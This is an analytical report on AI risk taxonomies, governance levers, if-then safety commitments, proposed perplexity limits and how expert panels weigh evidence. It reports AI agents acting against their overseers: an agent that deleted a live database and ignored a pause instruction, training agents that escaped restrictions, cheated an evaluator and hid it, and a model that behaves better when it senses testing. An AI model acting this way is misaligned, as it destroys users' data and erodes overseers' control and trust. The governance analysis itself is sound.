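| TC260 | Two classes: endogenous and application | Application |
| EU Code of Practice | None | None, unless the manipulation reaches a large scale |
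| Slattery and colleagues, causal | AI or "Other"; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse |

The database case is harder to classify. It fits best in Bengio and colleagues' chapter on reliability, because people could still stop the agent and change its permissions afterwards. A reader could also place it in their chapter on loss of control, because the agent did not follow an instruction to pause.

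The deletion fits at least three descriptions in TC260's framework. The framework classifies a model breaking rules to complete a task, or refusing a user's instructions, as an endogenous risk called "behaviour deviating from expectations". It classifies an agent using excessive permissions to carry out sensitive operations, or misunderstanding what its user wants, as an application risk. The choice matters because the framework has separate countermeasures for each class. The platform responded by keeping development away from live data, which supports treating the deletion as an application risk. Better training might have made the deletion less likely, but isolating live data limits the damage even when a model makes a mistake.

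Qiao and colleagues mention the deletion in a general discussion of how risks enter business processes, rather than under any of their five areas. Their definition of critical system risks covers infrastructure, public services and important decision-making, which leaves out an ordinary software company's database. If the same agent had deleted a hospital's patient records, the case would clearly fit the definition, even though the technical fault would be identical.

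The deletion doesn't fit any of the four risks in the EU's Code either, which is reasonable because the Code is about large-scale harm. The omission is a problem only if someone treats the four risks as a complete list. Small failures can be early warnings of larger ones, and a regulator that collected only cases matching the four risks would miss those warnings.

The cloned voices are easier to place because a person clearly intended the harm. Qiao and colleagues put the FBI's case under misuse and crime, and Slattery and colleagues have a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation that mentions impersonation. But the same recording could fit different categories depending on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants money is committing fraud, while one who wants sensitive information from an official may be spying for a foreign state.

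### How good are the schemes?

A good scheme should have a category for every risk in its scope, and as few risks as possible should fit more than one. Different people should sort the same case in the same way, and the categories should stay the same long enough for readers to compare one year with the next. Researchers have measured some of these properties, mostly for the MIT database.

Kobie reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that the most comprehensive framework in the database's first version covered only 70% of the 23 subdomains. In the current version, about five of the 74 frameworks (7%) mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and about two (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure how many frameworks mention the risks, not how serious the risks are. A framework may omit a subject because the subject is new,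 falls outside the framework's scope or seems unimportant to its authors.

The coding rates of 86% and 87% partly measure how clearly the entries were written. Many of the uncoded entries were too vague to sort or did not describe a risk. One, for example, read only "Governance - Regulation". The rates therefore do not show what share of the world's risks the taxonomies cover.

Nobody knows how many frameworks the database still lacks. Slattery and colleagues found only 21 of the first 43 documents by searching research databases, and the other 22 came from citations and experts' suggestions. Experts later recommended another 31 that met the criteria. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the nine frameworks added that December brought about 200 new entries. That is about 22 per framework, close to the overall average of 23, so each new framework still adds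 about as many entries as before. But different frameworks often describe the same risk in different words, so the number of separate risks is probably far below the total of 1,725 entries.

Categories overlap partly because people use the same word for different risks. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. Their domain taxonomy puts leaks under "privacy and security" and malicious surveillance under "malicious actors". They found that many other taxonomies have overlapping categories in order to be comprehensive, while others are short and clear but leave out a lot.

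In a report, a cross-reference is enough to deal with overlap between categories, but in statistics overlap leads to double counting. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, can count an incident under several of its 13 kinds of harm, so the 13 totals would add up to more incidents than took place.

Agreement between coders is harder to judge, because two people will agree on some cases by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

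κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 80 out of 100 incidents and use three categories equally often, they would agree on about 33 by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If both instead put 85 of the incidents into one category and split the rest evenly between the other two, they would agree on about 73 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.25. Whether 80% agreement is a good result therefore depends on how often the coders use each category.

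The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify incidents by harm. The model's agreement with the consensus of human experts is comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. This is encouraging, but the repository publishes no figure, so readers cannot tell how well the two experts agree. The lowest severity level also includes every incident with no reported harm of that kind, so that level probably dominates and would inflate a simple percentage of agreement.

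*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, a Chinese study of language-model risks by 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), also combines AI with human experts. It uses a standard "risk label card" for each real case, which should make coders' disagreements easier to see. The three international reports do not appear to have tested their categories in this way. The deleted database suggests that coders would disagree fairly often, at least about AI agents.

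China's framework is a useful test of how stable risk categories are because it has had three versions in three years. The 2024 version had two classes, endogenous and application risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies. The 2025 version added derivative risks. The 2026 version kept all three classes but gave agents and robots their own headings under application risks. Wen Yuheng attributes the new headings to AI systems that now carry out tasks, so their online actions can have physical effects.

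China's 2024 version already dealt with ethical and cognitive problems, as SESEC notes, but placed them under application risks. The social effects of AI were therefore not a new concern in 2025, although someone comparing the first and third versions might think so. The categories changed more than the concerns did. Content can also change while headings stay the same, as when Bengio and colleagues kept their three headings from one edition to the next but narrowed what those headings cover.

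New categories are sometimes necessary. The MIT harm taxonomy started with ten kinds of harm from an earlier scheme, then added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. Leaving these out would have kept the scheme stable, but serious cases would have had no suitable category. It is better to re-sort the old incidents whenever a category changes. This used to take a lot of work, but a language model can now reclassify a whole database quickly, provided that experts check a sample.

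Risks can also be sorted on more than one basis. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers have labelled more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, actor, industry sector and stage of the AI life cycle at once. A printed report still needs a single order of chapters, but an annex could list several labels for each risk. A health ministry could then find everything about hospitals, and a police force everything about fraud, in the same evidence.

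## Defining governance levers and tying them to findings

A minister can learn what could go wrong from a list of sorted risks, but to act on it, the minister also needs to know what means are available and which findings justify using them. Almost any such means counts as a governance lever, so a useful entry in a list of levers specifies who acts, what they do and what should change as a result. "Safer AI" lacks all three. A more useful entry is "The health ministry pays hospitals to keep offline backups, so that fewer of them pay ransoms", even though it doesn't mention AI.

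### Ways to sort levers

Many lists of governance levers separate binding rules from voluntary ones, but a single document can be partly both. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such initiatives are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some of the practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Under that law, a developer can choose and later revise its promises, but it cannot ignore them.

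Levers can also be sorted by who uses them. Qiao and colleagues want each actor's responsibilities to reflect what it actually controls among models, interfaces, permissions and applications, what information it can access, and how well it can respond. By that rule, a developer should be responsible for how a model is trained, and a company that gives an agent access to a live database should be responsible for that decision.

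Sorting governance levers by point of intervention shows when each one stops working. The table applies this method to criminals who use an AI model to lock hospitals' files. The right-hand column covers the case where they have already downloaded an open-weight model.

| Point of intervention | Example | Does it still help after the download? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power | Hardly, unless the criminals need to rent it |
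| Training | The developer removes attack instructions from the training data | No |
| Release | The developer tests hacking skills and delays or restricts release | No |
| Use | The provider blocks suspicious accounts; software makers patch flaws faster | Blocking accounts doesn't, but patching does |
| Recovery | Hospitals keep backups and practise restoring them | Yes |

A finding that downloadable models can carry out such attacks is therefore mainly a reason to invest in patching and backups. If the finding is instead about a model that its developer has not yet released, every lever in the table is still available.

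In 1983 the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the tools of government by the resource they use: information, legal authority, money or organisation. To get hospitals to keep backups, a government can publish guidance, pass a law, pay for the equipment or have a public agency do the work. Sorting tools this way helps a minister who has a budget but no majority for a new law. It also shows how little an international panel can do by itself, since information is the only one of the four it has in any quantity.

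### Published inventories

Researchers have compiled long lists of levers, mostly from a technical point of view. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) arranges the field as a grid of actions (assess, gain access, verify, secure, put rules into practice or monitor the wider ecosystem) and what they apply to (data, computing power, models or deployment). Verifying computing power, for example, includes methods a company could use to prove how much it used for a training run without revealing trade secrets. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold needs such a method, and the grid helps to show which rules nobody can yet enforce.

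*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by Saeri and colleagues (2025), extracts 831 measures from 13 earlier frameworks. It sorts them into governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. These categories mostly describe what an organisation does about its own AI systems, so an internal safety committee fits easily, while a tax on computing power has no obvious place.

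The UN Panel has also inventoried corporate, national and international instruments. It finds that dozens of distinct instruments already in use "seek to embed ethics and human rights in AI systems". It describes them as fragmented and concentrated among a few corporations, and says they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. The Panel lists the lack of such measurement among its evidence gaps and plans a thematic brief on it, but neither of the two briefs it had published by early December 2026 covers the subject.

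Measuring effectiveness is much harder than counting instruments. An inventory can show that 30 countries have adopted an instrument, but not whether it works. To find out whether a duty to report incidents works, researchers would have to compare harm before and after its introduction, or between similar countries with and without it. Such a duty also brings more incidents to light, so the recorded total could rise while the actual harm falls.

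### What the three assessments leave out

The risk-management chapter of Bengio and colleagues' report has five parts: technical and institutional challenges, risk management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, open-weight models, and societal resilience. The first four deal mainly with AI systems and the organisations that build them, while the last also covers people harmed by systems they have never used. This order suits a report on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but it is less suited to labour market impacts, one of the report's two systemic risks, because a developer's safeguards cannot replace lost wages.

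None of the five headings mentions tax, liability or competition law. Each of these levers would match a risk that the assessments describe:

- Taxes could pay for retraining or support for people whose jobs disappear, or shift some of the gains from owners to workers.
- Liability law could make a developer or deployer pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to prevent harm that no regulator has thought of.
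- Competition authorities could act when a few companies control something that everybody else needs.

The UN Panel covers more of this ground, calling for investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions and citing work by the International Monetary Fund on fiscal policy and by the OECD on competition. But the description of its inventory is narrower than its findings. The Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and warns that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. Competition law is an obvious lever here, but few people would describe it as a way to embed ethics in an AI system, so a reader who went straight from the finding to the inventory could miss it.

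A panel could describe what such levers have done in other industries without breaking the rule against prescribing policy.

### How ready are 24 countries?

Qiao and colleagues list governance levers and also assess how prepared countries are to use them. They define governance readiness as how prepared a country is for frontier AI risks, judged by arrangements that the public can verify. These include laws, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance, incident reporting, capacity building and international cooperation.

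The assessment covered 24 countries on six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation. They did worse in three other dimensions: technical safety and testing, checks on compliance, and accountability together with governance of the wider AI ecosystem.

For some indicators, at most seven of the countries (fewer than 30%) had "relatively stable arrangements". These include one indicator covering risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control over deployment, and another covering the reporting of incidents and near misses. The gaps were also particularly clear in emergency response, in learning from incidents, and in exchanging risk information and holding exercises across borders.

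This pattern is plausible because a government can set up an AI office in months but needs years to train people who can test a frontier model. The UN Panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A new office without such staff would still raise a country's score for institutions.

The method relies on public documents, which show what a government has announced, so a law that nobody enforces can look the same as one that works. A country that tests models in secret would get too little credit. Some indicators also combine areas in which the same country could rate very differently. One covers data governance, supply chain security and the governance of open-source ecosystems, so it is unclear how to rate a country with strong privacy law and no policy on open-weight models.

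The sample has 24 countries, so changing the judgement about one moves a percentage by about four points. Qiao and colleagues chose the sample for their own analysis and warn against reading it as a ranking or generalising to other countries. The results are a reasonable guide to common gaps, but they don't show that better-prepared countries suffer less harm.

The choice of indicators also influences the report's recommendations. The report finds gaps in verification and incident reporting, then recommends joint action on both. If the assessment had included an indicator for compensating victims, it might have found a gap there too and recommended closing it.

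### From a finding to a decision

Once a panel has described the levers, someone has to decide which findings are serious enough to justify using one. AI companies increasingly decide this in advance through if-then commitments, which require them to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. In his foreword to Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Vaishnaw, names such commitments among the practical ways to reduce high-impact failures.

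The rule for help with biological weapons shows how this works. The details come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

1. *Threshold.* The company describes the capability that matters. In this framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
2. *Test.* Staff or outside experts check whether the model has reached the threshold, for example by comparing how well novices do with and without it.
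3. *Safeguard.* A model at this level needs protection against misuse before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and its weights need protection against theft. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards are also necessary during development.
4. *Decision.* The company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and then release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

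The threshold depends on a threat model, which identifies the step at which AI would help an attacker most. If a lack of materials is actually what holds attackers back, a threshold based on knowledge will trigger safeguards too early.

Whether safeguards are required can also depend on how a rule treats an inconclusive test. In an invented example, 30 novices attempt a harmless substitute task with the model and 30 attempt it without. Twelve succeed with the model and eight without it, a difference of 13 percentage points. With such small groups, the margin of error is about 24 points either way, so the model may have helped a lot or not at all. This result would trigger a rule that requires safeguards unless a test *rules out* meaningful help, but not a rule that requires them only once a test *shows* meaningful help.

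Several companies took the more cautious approach in 2025, when they added safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. This approach leads to some unnecessary restrictions, which hinder legitimate biologists. But omitting a necessary safeguard could lead to an epidemic, so the cautious approach is the better default for this risk. It would be hard to defend for a capability that could at worst produce more spam.

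The EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure but gives companies less freedom. Providers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it is. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it. Providers still propose their own tiers, but a regulator can challenge them, which is the main advantage over a purely voluntary framework.

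These rules have already had some effect. The UN Panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. However, a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover what a company does with a model before then. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's staff already use the stronger model, so it could speed up AI research or cause an accident inside the company without being released.

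Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has since adopted a rule for internal use, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait doesn't depend on a capability score, so nobody can dispute whether the model has reached the threshold. The wait helps only if evaluators can find the important problems in that time.

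Competition puts pressure on all such rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that expects its rivals to be careless therefore has a reason to relax its own rules. A shared limit is one way to avoid this problem.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

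Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal has two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

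The proposal is incomplete as an if-then rule. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but gives no value for the first threshold. It states the required safeguard more clearly. Companies could not pass the first threshold unless people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

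Competition law also matters, though lists of AI levers tend to omit it. Authorities may treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop as collusion, even if its purpose is safety. Companies might therefore need government approval or legislation before they could make such a limit binding on each other.

### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or text fragment. To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

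loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Lower is better for both measures, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain value.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. This is plausible because good prediction often requires more than knowledge of grammar. For example, being able to follow a correct proof helps in predicting its last line.

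Perplexity also covers a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark. Developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, when it is easier to stop than it would be with a finished model ready to sell.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.904 for GPT-4o, from 2024, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47% and then 48%. These steps are larger than they look because code contains many tokens that are easy to predict, so the remaining mistakes are mostly on the hard ones.

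Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This affects how far apart any limits should be. The gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model equals about 16 months of progress at the old pace but only about ten weeks at the new one. If companies set limits 0.03 apart, they might have to show new safeguards five times a year.

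Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text behind the figures is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Newer models may also do better on this test because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that code, web pages and miscellaneous texts gave much the same results for 19 open-weight models. This makes the concern about code less serious, though it doesn't directly test OpenAI's models.

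Different companies' numbers are not comparable either. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra one of 0.761, but each company used its own texts and units, so the lower loss does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text better. A fair comparison would require a common set of texts and a correction for how each company splits text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could create such a test fairly easily.

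### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. He agrees with OpenAI that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool, but he disagrees with using it as the basis for a limit.

His first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. To show this, he compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

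| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores range from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

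This is a convincing argument against relying on loss alone. But the table also partly supports Pachocki, because the model with by far the lowest loss has by far the highest score. Loss distinguishes poorly between models that are close together, which is where a company and an inspector would be most likely to disagree.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could game the limit. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under this limit they would want a worse score. A developer could change how training ends or use a different training objective to raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, which makes the perplexity infinite,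 however capable the model is otherwise.

An auditor would notice the missing Z at once. Subtler changes are harder to judge, because a developer may have a legitimate reason to use a new training objective. Kaplan argues that a low score on a capability index is harder to fake, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is true of released models, but a company could show evaluators a badly configured version of an internal model while its own staff use a better one.

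He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, and a mistake in how one is scored can teach a model to collect points in ways nobody wanted. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four models that had the same training after pretraining. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

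Four models from one company provide weak evidence, and Kaplan himself calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed. OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, leaving people less of it to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too. Nobody has published enough evidence to show which of the two dangers is greater.

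### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov fitted a formula to the 19 open-weight models in his sample, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a range of 35% to 75%.

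If the same holds for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would roughly halve the pace, so a gain of 30 points would take a little over four years instead of a little over two. Ivanov calls this the most the limit could achieve, and the real effect may well be smaller. His data come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and later stages, but under a limit they would shift money and researchers from pretraining to the later stages, as Kaplan predicts.

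Larsen and colleagues point to another weakness, which they call an overhang. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods but would not be allowed to use them in the largest models. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, progress could jump. In the meantime, somebody could steal the unused methods. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party oversees it, because the delay gives people time to work on safety. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

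Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what matters than loss alone, but it leaves open what to do when the measures disagree. A company could have to stop when any one of them reaches its limit, or only when all of them do, and the first rule could require a stop much earlier.

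Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could test the strongest internal models and compare the version they receive with the one staff use. They would also make a perplexity limit easier to enforce, since they could look for training changes made only to raise the loss.

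## Weighing evidence and reaching agreement

Governments usually have to choose limits and safeguards before researchers have finished studying the AI systems. An expert panel can help, but readers of its report need to know which evidence it accepted, how sure it is of its findings and who had final control over the wording.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may adopt rules that don't work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They describe the same tension in their chapter on future capabilities, where policymakers could underestimate abilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that never become practical applications.

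The UN Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" but warns only about waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. The Panel's press release uses nearly the same wording, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so this is probably a difference of emphasis and not a dispute. Even so, someone who read only the Panel's version could conclude that acting earlier is always better.

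When evidence is weak, a duty to report incidents is easier to justify than a ban on a type of model. The duty imposes little burden, a government can easily repeal it, and it produces some of the missing evidence. A ban may prevent researchers from learning whether the banned models were dangerous.

### Which sources count

The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed papers, but AI panels would fall behind if they did the same. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment and Oxford Martin School, 2024) that researchers often publish important AI work without peer review and that companies own much of the newest data.

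Bengio and colleagues accept a broad range of published evidence, including company reports. They mark a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. Of the first 40 references, 31 have an asterisk, mostly because they are companies' descriptions of their own models. This warns readers of a possible conflict of interest without excluding information that nobody else has.

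The label isn't fully reliable, though. The paper on AlphaFold 3 has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The rule also ignores funding, so a company-funded paper from a university team gets no mark. A label showing whether anybody outside the company has checked the result would be more useful. The UN Panel's reference list has no such marks, although it includes documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

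The Panel had better sources for its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). The brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. Because OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face was a victim, an account based on disclosures from both companies is more credible than a statement from OpenAI alone.

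### Combining experiments, incidents and theory

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for harm from AI-generated media, for example, but the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each type of evidence has limits. An incident proves that something can happen in real use but not how often it does, and an experiment can isolate a cause only under artificial conditions. Researchers can use theory to describe an event that has never happened, but not to show that it will happen.

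In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Outside experiments, people have used AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. Bengio and colleagues report both findings, which is better than averaging them into a "moderate" risk. A technique can work well and still be rare, perhaps because reaching an audience is harder than writing the text.

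Studies of the same question can also disagree. The UN Panel cites research showing that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies also used different data and methods, and the American figure covers only young workers. To find out, researchers would have to apply one method to the same age group in both countries. The Panel is more cautious in its list of evidence gaps, where it says current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

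According to its press notice, the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. A reader can therefore accept the account of the incident without accepting the predictions.

### What a cut-off date costs

Every panel has to stop collecting evidence at some point. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that appeared in February 2026. Their references include some exceptions, such as a DeepSeek report from December and an OECD study dated 2026. The UN Panel produced its *Preliminary Report* within about three months of its first meeting in March 2026. Its members met in person for three days and held more than 60 virtual meetings.

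Even the two months between cut-off and publication matter. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every 4.6 months, as in the UN Panel's chart, it grows by about 35% in that time.

New events can also change how readers should understand a finding. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. The incident at OpenAI, which began three months later, does not strictly contradict them, because they use "loss of control" for situations with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the agents. But a minister who relied on the February report in the autumn would have missed important new evidence. The *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July, also came too early to cover the incident.

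A benchmark score may be out of date within weeks, whereas the lack of systematic data on AI-enabled crime could last for years. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The UN Panel calls older capability results like these "a floor, not a ceiling", because models have improved since. The label is useful because it makes clear that the results probably understate current capabilities. It would not work for an older estimate of risk, because safeguards may have improved too.

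Thematic briefs shorten the delay. The Panel published its brief on the incident about two months after the events ended. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke points out that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel plans to post updated versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below, so readers can see what has changed.

### Saying how sure the experts are

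The IPCC has a formal language for uncertainty. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high.

AI panels would also benefit from assessing evidence and agreement separately. Experts widely agree that criminals use AI for scams, but they have little systematic data on how much harm results. There are many more studies of AI's effect on jobs, but economists disagree about how to interpret them. A report could call both subjects "uncertain", although the first needs better records and the second needs research into why the studies differ.

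When IPCC authors can also estimate a probability, they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

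The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms as intended. In a 2009 study, they asked 223 people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. In 2014 they published a larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean less likely, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely, than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought the estimates closer to the definitions.

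This kind of misreading matters a lot for rare disasters. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and calls it "very unlikely", a reader who takes the words to mean 20% will overestimate the expected loss tenfold.

Bengio and colleagues use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without attaching percentages. When they write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", one reader may assume a 60% chance and another 95%. They list evidence gaps in each section, and the UN Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but these lists don't show how sure the experts are of their other conclusions. AI panels could adopt the IPCC's confidence ratings now, since these don't require a probability, and add percentages only where they have a basis for them.

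### Scenarios and forecasts

For the future of AI capabilities, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios that the OECD developed:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need much human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Are useful assistants for structured reasoning and computer tasks | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
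| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the report gives no probabilities. A government can use them to test a plan, for example by asking whether a retraining programme would still make sense in each scenario. They are less helpful for deciding how much to spend preparing for each.

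Scenarios can also become outdated. The first one assumes that capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026. Progress could still stall later than the scenario assumed.

Forecasts are easier to check because they give a number and a date. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems. The UN Panel reported a leading score of 88% in July 2026. The forecast and the reported score may cover different sets of problems, but the Panel's set includes harder ones, so this difference doesn't explain why the forecast was too low.

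A specific forecast is useful even when it is wrong. If the experts had predicted only "major progress", nobody could have shown that they were too cautious, and the next panel would have had no reason to adjust its forecasts.

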